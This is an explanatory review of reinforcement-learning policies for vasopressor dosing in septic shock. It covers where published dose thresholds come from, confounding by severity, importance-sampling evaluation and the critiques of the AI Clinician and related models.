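# Unsafe vasopressor doses recommended by reinforcement-learning policies in intensive care

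## Vasopressors, their dose ranges and what a learned dosing policy is

Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Intensive-care units give them to patients in shock, most often as a continuous infusion of norepinephrine, and staff change the infusion rate many times over hours or days. Since 2017 researchers have used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, to derive dosing rules, called policies, from hospital records. Some policies recommend more of the drug than physicians give. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, found that 7.44% of one policy's doses exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), against 2.27% of physicians' doses. Whether such doses are unsafe depends on what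 the 0.75 cutoff means, and the clinical literature is not clear on that.

### Raising blood pressure in septic shock

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock the circulation also fails, and the risk of death is higher. Blood vessels widen and respond weakly to the hormones that normally tighten them, so blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood.

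Norepinephrine binds mainly to α1 receptors in the vessel walls. Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026) explain in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* that this constricts the arteries, which raises blood pressure, and the veins, which pushes stored blood back towards the heart. Norepinephrine also acts more weakly on β1 receptors, which makes the heart muscle contract harder.

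A pump delivers the drug, and a nurse adjusts the rate to keep the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure over a heartbeat, near a target. This is called titration. The nurse raises the rate when MAP falls below the target and lowers it when MAP rises above. The physician sets the target and decides what to do if the rate keeps climbing. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2026 *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend an initial target of 65 mmHg, with about 5 mmHg of leeway, or 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or older. Of the guideline panelists who routinely manage septic shock without a pressure line in an artery, 92% take a reading at least every 15 minutes in early shock or while doses are rising.

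Too little vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood. Observational studies link longer periods of low blood pressure with more deaths. Hiroto and colleagues summarize the randomized CENSER trial, in which early low-dose norepinephrine brought patients to their target sooner and with fewer heart and lung complications. The same group's analysis of a large intensive-care database suggests that starting doses of 0.025 or 0.05 µg/kg/min are too low to reach the target within an hour when hypotension is severe.

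Too much vasopressor cuts blood flow to the fingers, toes and gut and can disturb the heart's rhythm. In an observational study of 250 patients with septic shock, cited in the review by Hiroto and colleagues, 34% developed rhythm disturbances, and the risk rose with the maximum dose and the duration of the infusion. *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock* also lists damage to vessel linings and immune function among the harms, and warns that pressure targets above the usual 65 to 70 mmHg increase exposure to the drug without proven benefit.

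Clinicians set a target blood pressure and adjust the vasopressor dose until the patient reaches it. Doses therefore vary widely between patients, and any fixed limit on them needs careful examination.

### Where the dose thresholds come from

Fang and colleagues treat 0.1 to 0.2 µg/kg/min as a typical dose, anything above 0.5 as high, 0.75 as a threshold for higher mortality, and anything above 1 as a level at which 90% of patients die. The clinical papers behind these figures support some much more strongly than others.

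The typical range, 0.1 to 0.2, is the least well sourced. Its citation is to *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* (Bassi, Park and Azevedo, 2013), a narrative review about patients who need large doses, which gives no typical range. Other work makes 0.1 to 0.2 plausible but rather narrow. Many trials start norepinephrine at about 0.05 to 0.1, and *Frontiers in the diagnosis and treatment of sepsis-induced cardiomyopathy* gives 0.05 to 0.3 as the ordinary dose. In an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, Kasugai, Hirakawa and colleagues (2019) reported the highest dose in the first 24 hours for 152 patients with septic shock. The median was 0.24, and half of the patients were between 0.16 and 0.38.

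The review is a fair source for the 0.5 cutoff if the number is read as a convention. Bassi and colleagues found no agreed definition of refractory shock (shock that persists despite treatment), but trials often drew the line at 0.5. In one cohort they describe, 96% of the patients who died had received a maximum dose above 0.5, as had 24% of those who survived. In their table of studies, excerpted below, mortality tracks the cutoff only loosely.

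| Dose that defined severe shock (µg/kg/min) | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine above 0.3 | 33 | 48% at 28 days |
| Norepinephrine above 0.5 | 48 | 71% in intensive care |
| Norepinephrine or epinephrine above 0.5 | 48 | 80% at one year |
| Norepinephrine above 0.6 | 50 | 52% in intensive care |
| Norepinephrine above 0.9 | 59 | 68% in intensive care |
| Norepinephrine equivalent of 1 or more | 443 | 83% at 90 days |
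| Norepinephrine above 2, with dopamine above 25 | 17 | 47% in hospital |

Most of these groups were small, several came from trials of rescue drugs with their own entry rules, and follow-up differs from row to row. By 2026 the number 0.5 was part of a formal definition of refractory septic shock, along with signs of poor blood flow and failure to respond to fluids. Experts settled on it by consensus, according to Hiroto and colleagues.

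The figure of 0.75 µg/kg/min comes from Auchet, Regnier and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome of patients with septic shock and high-dose vasopressor therapy*. They reviewed the records of a 13-bed unit in Nancy, France, for 2008 to 2013 and selected 106 patients with septic shock who had received at least 1 µg/kg/min for an hour or longer. Within 28 days, 64 of them (60.4%) had died. The researchers computed each patient's mean dose over the whole course of treatment and found that a value of 0.75 best separated those who died from those who survived. Of the patients with a mean at or above it, 80.4% died, against 35.4% of the rest.

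This is an average over a course that typically lasted about 85 hours, which is different from a single dose. Every patient in the cohort, including all 42 survivors, received at least 1 µg/kg/min at some point. When Auchet and colleagues repeated the analysis with each patient's maximum dose, the cutoff was 2.30 µg/kg/min, three times the cutoff that Fang and colleagues apply to single doses. The mean also can't serve as a bedside limit, because clinicians can't compute it until the patient has died or come off the drug.

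The 90% figure comes from Martin, Medam and colleagues (2015), in *Norepinephrine*, who studied 324 patients with septic shock in one 15-bed unit between 2009 and 2013. Overall, 48% died, but among those who received more than 1 µg/kg/min, 90% died. In a statistical model that included other risk factors, such a dose was associated with 9.7 times the odds of death (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 23). Auchet and colleagues treated patients in the same dose range, in the same country and in nearly the same years, but 60% of their patients had died by day 28 and 65% by day 90. The dose alone can hardly explain death rates that differ this much between two units. Martin and colleagues caution that factors they did not measure may have influenced their result. *Effect of norepinephrine dosage on mortality in patients with septic shock*, a later study that found no effect of dose on mortality,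 identifies fluid resuscitation as one possible factor, because the patients who died in Martin's unit had not received the same volume of fluid as those who lived.

None of the 2026 vasopressor recommendations sets a maximum dose. The panel suggests adding a second drug, vasopressin, for patients on "escalating doses of norepinephrine", but doesn't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Individual units do specify doses in their protocols. The protocol in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* calls for vasopressin when norepinephrine above 0.1 fails to maintain blood pressure, and otherwise leaves the dose to the treating physician.

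### Why high doses and deaths go together

Physicians raise the dose when blood pressure stays low, so the sickest patients receive the highest doses. High doses will therefore correlate with death even if the drug harms nobody, a problem called confounding by severity.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Whatever the dose, 10% of 100 moderately ill patients die, as do 60% of 100 gravely ill patients. Physicians give a high dose to 10 of the first group and 90 of the second, and a low dose to the rest. Mortality is then 55% among the 100 patients on a high dose (1 + 54 deaths) and 15% among the 100 on a low dose (9 + 6 deaths), even though the dose has no effect on survival.

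Statistical adjustment corrects for severity only as far as the records measure it. Auchet and colleagues adjusted for SOFA, a score of organ failure, and the mean dose remained a strong predictor of death. Among patients with no limits set on their treatment, 23 of 27 died when the score was above 10 and the mean dose above 0.75, compared with 5 of 10 when only the dose was above its cutoff and 2 of 17 when only the score was. A high dose that continues for days also shows how poorly the vessels respond, hour after hour, which a score from the day of admission cannot capture. The link with death therefore need not mean that the drug did damage. Auchet and colleagues lean towards seeing prolonged high doses as a sign of uncontrolled circulatory failure, and think that very high doses given briefly and early may even help. Hiroto and colleagues also caution that a high dose may mark extreme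 shock without causing the death.

A trial that changed the dose without changing the severity of illness would settle the question. The closest evidence comes from using vasopressin to reduce the norepinephrine dose. *Vasoplegia treatments* reports that this did not lower the rate of serious adverse events. That is only weak evidence against the idea that norepinephrine causes most of the harm, since vasopressin also constricts vessels. In the Nancy cohort, six of the 106 patients developed dead tissue in fingers, toes or limbs, and four of them needed amputation. Three other patients died after the blood supply to the bowel failed. The researchers drew no conclusion about dose from so few events.

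Decisions to limit treatment also distort the records. EMCrit, a critical-care blog, describes how a customary maximum of 30 µg/min becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. If clinicians give up at that rate, no one survives above it, and the next retrospective study appears to confirm the limit. In Nancy, physicians had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 32 of the 69 patients who died within 90 days.

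Pharmacology does not set a maximum dose either, because the effect of these drugs grows with the logarithm of their concentration and does not level off at high doses. Doubling the dose from 0.5 to 1.0 therefore adds roughly as much pressure as doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2, so each further 0.1 adds less. Consistent with this, a study by Bosch and colleagues, cited by Hiroto and colleagues, found a much weaker pressure response in patients already on 0.3 or more. The dose above which no patient survived differs between cohorts. It was 2.22 in one and 3.8 in another, while a third had survivors above 4. A physician may have good reason to raise the dose to 1.0 for a patient whose MAP is 50 mmHg on 0.5, but the same dose would be dangerous for a patient whose MAP is 75 on 0.05.

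### Equivalents, salts and body weight

Many patients receive two or three vasopressors at once, so researchers convert each drug into the norepinephrine dose of similar strength and add the results to get the norepinephrine equivalent. Auchet and colleagues count 1 µg of epinephrine as 1 µg of norepinephrine, so 0.15 of one plus 0.10 of the other is an equivalent dose of 0.25. Dopamine is far weaker, so researchers commonly divide its dose by 100. Vasopressin is dosed in units per minute regardless of body weight, and research groups use different factors to convert it. *Initiating angiotensin II at lower vasopressor doses in vasodilatory shock* reports that the ATHOS-3 trial of angiotensin II, another vasopressor, admitted only patients with an equivalent dose above 0.2, so a different conversion factor would have changed which patients could enter.

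Manufacturers supply norepinephrine as a salt, usually the bitartrate, and hospitals may state the dose as the weight of the salt or of the norepinephrine in it (the base). The common form of the salt weighs about twice as much as the base it contains, so one country may record an infusion as 1.0 µg/kg/min and another may record the same infusion as 0.5.

This matters for the 0.75 threshold. Auchet and colleagues state their doses as bitartrate, so their 0.75 corresponds to about 0.38 as base. Most learned policies are built on records from hospitals in the United States, which normally chart the base. A researcher who applies 0.75 to those records without converting it is using a limit about twice as high as the one derived from the French data.

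Body weight makes a similar difference. The customary 30 µg/min is 0.43 µg/kg/min for a 70 kg patient and 0.30 µg/kg/min for a 100 kg patient.

### A dosing policy, with one patient as the example

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied reinforcement learning in intensive care, 16 of them on drug dosing. The studies all use the same vocabulary, which can be explained with one imaginary patient.

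The patient weighs 70 kg and has septic shock from pneumonia. Her stay is divided into four-hour steps. At the first step, her MAP is 56 mmHg, her blood lactate is raised, and she is receiving a vasopressor at 0.10 µg/kg/min. These values, together with her age, laboratory results and other measurements, make up her *state*. The *action* is the dose for the next four hours, which her physician sets at 0.20 µg/kg/min. At the next step, her MAP is 66 mmHg and she is in a new state. The *transition probability* is the probability of each new state, given the old state and the action. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened. In this example, it is +100 if she is alive after 90 days, −100 if she is not, and 0 at every step before that. Liu and colleagues describe a study of blood-glucose control that used the same two end scores.

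A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, either as one dose or as a set of probabilities over several doses. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Physicians also follow a policy, but it is unwritten, so researchers estimate it from the doses physicians gave. Suppose the database holds 100 states similar to the woman's first state, and physicians gave a dose of 0.10 in 50 of them, 0.20 in 40 and 0.50 in 10. The *physician policy* for that state is then a 50% chance of giving 0.10, a 40% chance of 0.20 and a 10% chance of 0.50.

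A program can learn a board game by trying bad moves and losing, but nobody may give this woman 1.0 µg/kg/min to see what happens. *Offline reinforcement learning* therefore uses only stored records, which contain outcomes only for doses that physicians gave. None of the 100 records similar to hers contains a dose of 1.0, so that dose is *out-of-distribution* for her state, and any value an algorithm assigns to it is an extrapolation.

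Most of the records come from MIMIC, a set of public databases from a single Boston hospital. MIMIC-III covers about 43,000 critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012, and its successor, MIMIC-IV, extends to later years. The policies have learned mostly from how clinicians at one hospital treated patients, and from data in which the sickest patients received the highest doses.

### Weighted importance sampling

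Once researchers have a new policy they want to know whether patients would do better under it, and again they have only the records of what physicians did. Estimating the answer from such records is *off-policy evaluation*. The commonest method, weighted importance sampling, averages the returns of past patients and gives more weight to those whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. For patient $i$ the weight is a product over all steps:

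$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{phys}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the denominator is the same probability under the physician policy. The estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Take the woman, who survived (return +100), and a man who died (return −100), with two decisions each and no discounting. Her first recorded dose, 0.20, had a probability of 0.4 under the physician policy and has 0.8 under the new one, a ratio of 2. For her second dose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. Her weight is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The man's first dose had a probability of 0.5 with physicians and has 0.3 with the new policy, and his second has 0.5 with both. His weight is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The estimate is

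(2.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−100)) / (2.4 + 0.6) = 180 / 3 = 60.

The physicians' average over these two patients is 0, which corresponds to 50% survival. The new policy's value of 60 corresponds to 80%, so it looks much better.

If the new policy instead recommends 1.0 µg/kg/min with certainty at the man's second step, where he received 0.50, and everything else is unchanged, the probability of his recorded dose under the new policy is 0. His weight is therefore 0, and he drops out of the sum. The estimate becomes 2.4 × 100 / 2.4 = 100, or survival for everyone. The policy's score improves because recommending a dose that neither patient received removes the only death in the data from the estimate.

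Real evaluations use thousands of patients, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Three days of treatment in four-hour steps involves 18 decisions. A ratio of 1.2 at every step gives a weight of about 27, while a ratio of 0.8 gives about 0.02, so a small number of patients can determine the result.

The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced the physician. Suppose the man had mottled skin, a sign of unstable shock, and his physician raised the dose because of it, but the database has no field for skin. The calculation then groups him with healthier patients who have the same charted numbers, and attributes his death to the dose when the unrecorded severity of his illness explains it.

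## 2017–2018: the first policies choose among five dose levels

Komorowski and three colleagues treated sepsis care as a reinforcement-learning problem in a 2016 workshop paper, and two larger studies followed. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on records of 17,898 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the AI Clinician from 17,083 admissions in the same database and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. Both policies chose one of five vasopressor levels and one of five levels of intravenous fluid rather than exact doses. The top vasopressor level covered everything above about 0.45 µg/kg/min.

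### Cutting the records into states and actions

Both teams used data from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, divided into at most 18 four-hour steps. For each step they collected 47 or 48 variables, such as blood pressure, lactate, age and the SOFA organ-failure score, and averaged or summed repeated readings. Raghu and colleagues gave these numbers to one network directly and to another in compressed form. Komorowski and colleagues grouped similar steps into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as a single state.

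The action was the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor rate within the four hours, in norepinephrine equivalents. "No drug" formed a level of its own, and the researchers divided the remaining doses of each drug into quarters with equal numbers of records. Five levels of each drug give 25 possible actions. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, applied the same procedure to MIMIC-III and published the limits:

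| Level | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Intravenous fluid (mL per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | up to 0.08 | up to 50 |
| 2 | above 0.08, up to 0.20 | above 50, up to 152 |
| 3 | above 0.20, up to 0.45 | above 152, below 500 |
| 4 | above 0.45, up to 189.08 | 500 to 10,000 |

The AI Clinician's vasopressor limits were nearly the same, at 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45.

The levels are coarse even at ordinary doses. The imaginary woman's two doses, 0.10 and 0.20 µg/kg/min, both fall in level 2, so they would appear in the training data as the same action.

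Four-hour steps also hide brief changes in blood pressure and dose. Suppose her MAP falls to 45 mmHg for 15 minutes, a nurse raises the rate to 0.50 until it recovers, and her MAP is 68 for the rest of the step. The average MAP is then about 67, but the highest rate puts the action in level 4. The record used to train the algorithm therefore shows a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received the top dose.

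### Learning a value for each action

Raghu and colleagues gave a reward of +15 at the end of the record if the patient survived the hospital stay, −15 if not, and 0 at every earlier step. Their networks learned a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from giving action $a$ in state $s$ and the best available treatment afterwards. In its simplest form, Q-learning updates this value after each recorded step:

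$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is any of the 25 actions available there, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the value changes. Say the woman's level 2 dose has a value of 6, and the best action in her next state has a value of 10. With no reward yet, $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the new value is 6 + 0.1 × (9.9 − 6) = 6.39. After many passes through the records, the reward at the end of each stay also affects the values of earlier decisions. The finished policy picks the action with the highest value in each state.

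To estimate the value of the physicians' treatment, Raghu and colleagues used SARSA, a related method that replaces the best next action with the one the physician took. If that action has a value of 8, the value of the woman's dose moves only to 6.19. Q-learning can use the value of an action that no similar patient received, and because it takes the highest value, it favors actions that the network has overrated. Because Q-values are often too high, Raghu and colleagues used one network to choose the next action and another to value it, and capped the target values at ±15.

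The AI Clinician used a table of states instead of a neural network. Its developers counted how often each action led from one cluster of patients to another, discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best action for each cluster from the resulting probabilities. As in the imaginary woman's case, they set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not.

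### How often the policies chose a vasopressor

Raghu's networks used vasopressors sparingly, as physicians did, and the network that worked from compressed measurements matched physicians most closely. Both networks also often chose a middle level of vasopressor with no fluid. Raghu and colleagues charted the choices across the 25 actions but gave no percentages, so it's hard to say how much the rates of use differed.

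Later that year Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added small rewards during the stay for falling lactate and falling SOFA scores. A one-unit fall in lactate earned about 1.5 points, far more than the 0.25 for a two-point fall in SOFA. They compared the policy with physicians' treatment at three levels of illness. The two were similar when the SOFA score was 15 or lower but differed above 15, which the researchers thought was probably because the records contained very few such patients. They warned against relying on the policy for this group, which includes many of the people most likely to need large doses.

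Other early policies recommended too little treatment for the sickest patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on a similar MIMIC-III cohort and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm gave a higher rating to minimal treatment, which physicians had hardly ever tried.

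The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than physicians gave, which later drew criticism. Physicians in the outside hospitals gave a vasopressor 17% of the time, while the policy recommended one 30% of the time. When physicians' doses differed from the recommendation, they were lower in 75% of cases. Among patients who on average received less than the policy recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min, and half of the shortfalls were between 0.04 and 0.27. Komorowski and colleagues suggested that earlier use of low-dose vasopressors might spare patients excessive fluid, and the policy recommended less fluid on average.

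### The top level has no ceiling

Level 4 contains every threshold that researchers might use to call a dose high or unsafe: the 0.5 µg/kg/min in the definition of refractory shock, the 0.75 that Fang and colleagues apply, and 1.0. A recommendation of level 4 could therefore correspond to 0.5 or 2 µg/kg/min, and the policy's output does not distinguish them. Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of how useful such advice is at the bedside. The upper end of their table, 189.08, would be more than 13 milligrams a minute for a 70 kg patient and is almost certainly a charting error. It does not work as a limit because it is just the largest number in the data.

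The problem begins in training, when the algorithm learns a single value for level 4 in each state from all the patients who received any dose in that range. If a dose of 0.5 helps patients in some state and a dose of 2 harms them, the algorithm can only learn a blend of the two effects.

Komorowski and colleagues converted each level back into a dose by using its median. Level 4 covers the top quarter of non-zero doses, so its median is the dose that one in eight non-zero records exceeds. This median is calculated from the doses physicians gave and doesn't show which dose within the range the policy would have chosen. If the median were 0.7, the calculation would count a physician who gave 0.5 as 0.2 too low and one who gave 2.0 as 1.3 too high, even though both followed a recommendation of level 4. The reported shortfall of 0.13 depends on this use of medians.

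Sudden dose changes are equally hard to detect. A move from level 3 to level 4 could be an increase from 0.44 to 0.46 or from 0.21 to 2. Researchers can count how often a five-level policy chooses its top level, but they can't count its doses above 0.75 without assuming a dose for that level.

### The estimated survival gains

Raghu and colleagues reported in their first paper that their policy could reduce hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points, from 13.7%. They estimated the policy's average return and converted it into a death rate, using the relation between return and mortality under physicians' treatment. The estimated mortality was 11.2% ± 0.4 for the better network and 13.9% ± 0.5 for physicians. The central estimates differ by 2.7 points, and the difference reaches 3.6 only if both errors are counted in full in the policy's favor.

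The AI Clinician's estimated advantage was much larger. On the outside admissions, the median value was 56.9 for physicians and 84.5 for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues give a formula for converting such values into mortality rates. Over 18 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the +100 reward for survival shrinks to about 84, so the physicians' 56.9 corresponds to about 16% mortality, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to no deaths, or about 2% mortality if the average stay was 13 steps. Better dosing of two treatments could hardly save nearly every patient with sepsis, so the estimate is almost certainly far too high.

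Weighted importance sampling makes such results likely because its estimates depend on few patients. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole data set. With one version of the method, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to be the best, because the only patients still counted were those well enough to need neither drug.

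Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more patients in the calculation by assuming that the policy would choose its recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining actions. Every patient then has some weight, but often very little. If physicians gave the recorded action with a probability of 0.3, a match with the policy's recommendation multiplies a patient's weight by 3.3, while a mismatch multiplies it by about 0.0014. A single mismatch therefore leaves a patient with less than 0.1% of the weight that a match would have given.

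The team tested some of its assumptions. It chose the best of 500 candidate models on held-out Boston patients before testing it on data from the outside hospitals. It also re-estimated the physicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The lower confidence limit for the AI Clinician exceeded the upper limit for physicians in 66.4% of these clusterings, so the result depended partly on how the researchers grouped the patients.

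### Mortality and the dose difference

Both teams also presented simpler evidence. Raghu and colleagues subtracted the dose given from the dose recommended at each step, grouped the steps by this difference, and plotted the share of patients in each group who died. Mortality was generally lowest near zero and rose as the difference grew in either direction, forming a U-shaped curve. They took this as a sign that the policy was valid. In their second paper, however, the best outcomes at SOFA scores above 15 did not occur at zero.

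Komorowski and colleagues found the same U shape after averaging the difference over each patient's stay. Imperial BRC (2018), a research center involved in the work, announced that the system had matched or beaten doctors' decisions 98% of the time, and that patients were less likely to survive when doctors departed from its advice. IEEE Spectrum, in *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, said that the recommended treatments were more likely to keep patients alive, but also that nobody had tried the system on real patients.

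The curve cannot support these claims, because confounding by severity can produce it even when the drug has no effect on survival. The example below uses invented patients and two absurd policies, one that never gives a vasopressor and one that always recommends twice the physician's dose.

| Dose given (µg/kg/min) | Patients | Deaths | Difference if the policy never treats | Difference if the policy doubles the dose |
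|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 30 (20%) | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 (50%) | −0.60 | +0.60 |

For both policies, never treating and doubling the dose, mortality is lowest where the recommended dose matches the dose given, and it rises steadily as the two diverge. The data therefore appear to support both policies, even though they give opposite advice for every patient on the drug. Never treating produces the left arm of the U-shaped mortality curve, and doubling produces the right arm.

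Gottesman and colleagues ran this kind of check on real data. They drew the curve for their learned policy, for a policy that chose at random, and for one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. The five dose levels contributed to this because the typical doses in all but the top level are so small compared with the largest doses in the data that most recommendations look like zero on the plot. The critique appeared in May 2018, five months before the AI Clinician, and Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both papers.

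The AI Clinician's published figures suggest that the same thing happened there. Physicians' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendation 58% of the time. But physicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the policy recommended none 70% of the time. If these percentages refer to the same steps, both chose zero in at least 53% of them and agreed on a nonzero dose in at most about 5%, so agreement mostly meant that the patient was not on a vasopressor. Averaging over the stay is another flaw, because a patient who received 0.3 too much in one step and 0.3 too little in the next counts as a perfect match.

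### Rebuilding and moving the policies

Small technical choices can change what such a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point. On average, the four later policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Choosing at random among the 25 actions would give 4% agreement.

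The problem persists with neural networks. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* tested the type of network that Raghu and colleagues had used, and found that changing the input variables, the length of the time step, the reward or the random seed could significantly alter the policy. The position paper *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data and found that random policies scored better than learned ones with some combinations of reward and evaluation method.

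At least one rebuild of the model also tended to treat more than physicians did. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians gave neither fluid nor vasopressor about 25% of the time, and every learned policy withheld both less often. The policies used different sets of patient measurements, so no single choice of inputs explains the pattern.

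Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on data from many other hospitals, but had to exclude 331 of 459 intensive-care units because their records were too sparse. They also had to use death in hospital as the outcome, since the database did not record survival at 90 days.

Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, applied the design to emergency care at 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania, with records starting at hospital arrival. They kept the four-hour steps and 25 actions but trained a new policy on these patients. Their work shows that the design can be applied in another setting, but it does not show whether a policy trained in intensive care would suit people who have just arrived.

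Later studies have kept much of this design. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes later sepsis research as consistently using the same data and problem definition, although most newer work has replaced clusters with continuous patient states. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several later studies that kept the four-hour step and tested their policies only on past records.

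Gains on newer data have been smaller and less uniform. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) evaluated a policy trained on 21,065 patients from MIMIC-IV. The policy's estimated value was 2.97 points above that of the treating clinicians (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). In complex cases, where the viable treatments varied widely, it was 1.43 points below the clinicians' (interval −4.21 to 1.83). Because that interval includes zero, the result does not show that the policy was worse than clinicians in complex cases, but the policy's advantage was significantly smaller there than in other cases.

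## 2019–2020: why the policies asked for more than physicians gave

The AI Clinician recommended a vasopressor nearly twice as often as physicians gave one. Physicians might start the drug too late, or the gap might come from flaws in the records and the training. Critics raised the second possibility within months of publication, and later studies found several flaws that could push a policy towards more vasopressor.

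### The dispute over normal blood pressure

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that the AI Clinician might recommend vasopressors for patients whose blood pressure was normal. Evidence-based practice reserves these drugs for hypotension. Jeter, Josef and colleagues defined hypotension as a MAP below 65 mmHg and regarded treatment above that level as simply harmful. They argued that the AI Clinician's design offered "no guarantee" against such a recommendation, but they had not obtained its code and did not show that it had ever made one.

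The reward depended only on survival, so it did not tie vasopressor use to blood pressure. A four-hour step can also hide a brief fall in pressure, so an algorithm could learn from the records that patients with normal pressure should get vasopressors.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had all received both fluid and a vasopressor, 40% of whom died, and shortened the time step to one hour. By the usual estimate, the best new policy would have cut mortality to about 30%. The one patient whose course they plotted gives little reason to trust that estimate. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's MAP was below 65 for much of the time, but the policy recommended no treatment. This is undertreatment, the opposite of the error they had warned about. They attributed the problem partly to importance sampling, which lets a policy score well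 by departing from physicians' decisions on the sickest patients.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They wrote that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment, and that critics should not judge it as a finished medical device.

They defended giving vasopressors at normal blood pressure by appealing to clinical equipoise, meaning that experts do not know which treatment is better. Nobody had established when to start the drug, how much fluid to give or which blood pressure to aim for, so using the drug more often than physicians did was not in itself an error. They described the AI Clinician's strategy as giving less fluid and putting more patients on a low dose, mostly below 0.22 µg/kg/min, whether or not the patients were in shock.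 They cited the CENSER trial of early norepinephrine in support. They also granted that this first model could have learned some wrong decisions.

The equipoise argument is reasonable within limits. CENSER tested early norepinephrine in patients with septic shock, so it supports starting the drug sooner when blood pressure is low but isn't evidence for giving it to patients whose pressure is normal.

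Komorowski and colleagues also defended the reward. They argued that trials comparing blood-pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improved short-term measures such as urine output or oxygenation had sometimes worsened survival. They agreed that the four-hour time step was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise between the data available and the need to follow acute changes.

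Komorowski and colleagues criticized the rebuilt version most sharply. It used a different model and a fraction of the original data, and it excluded everyone who had received only one of the drugs or neither, although whether to start a drug at all is among the hardest decisions in medicine. The plotted patient was also unusual, because physicians had tolerated a MAP of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the dose. Komorowski and colleagues suspected that they had a reason that wasn't in the records. They are right that one such patient can't show how a policy behaves in general.

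The AI Clinician's developers gave a weaker answer to another criticism. Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 candidate models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than physicians did. The developers replied that the estimate for such a policy uses only patients who received neither drug, who are the healthiest, and that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than physicians gave. But the AI Clinician and the physicians agreed mostly on giving no vasopressor, so the patients who kept most of their statistical weight in its estimate were probably also mostly patients not on the drug.

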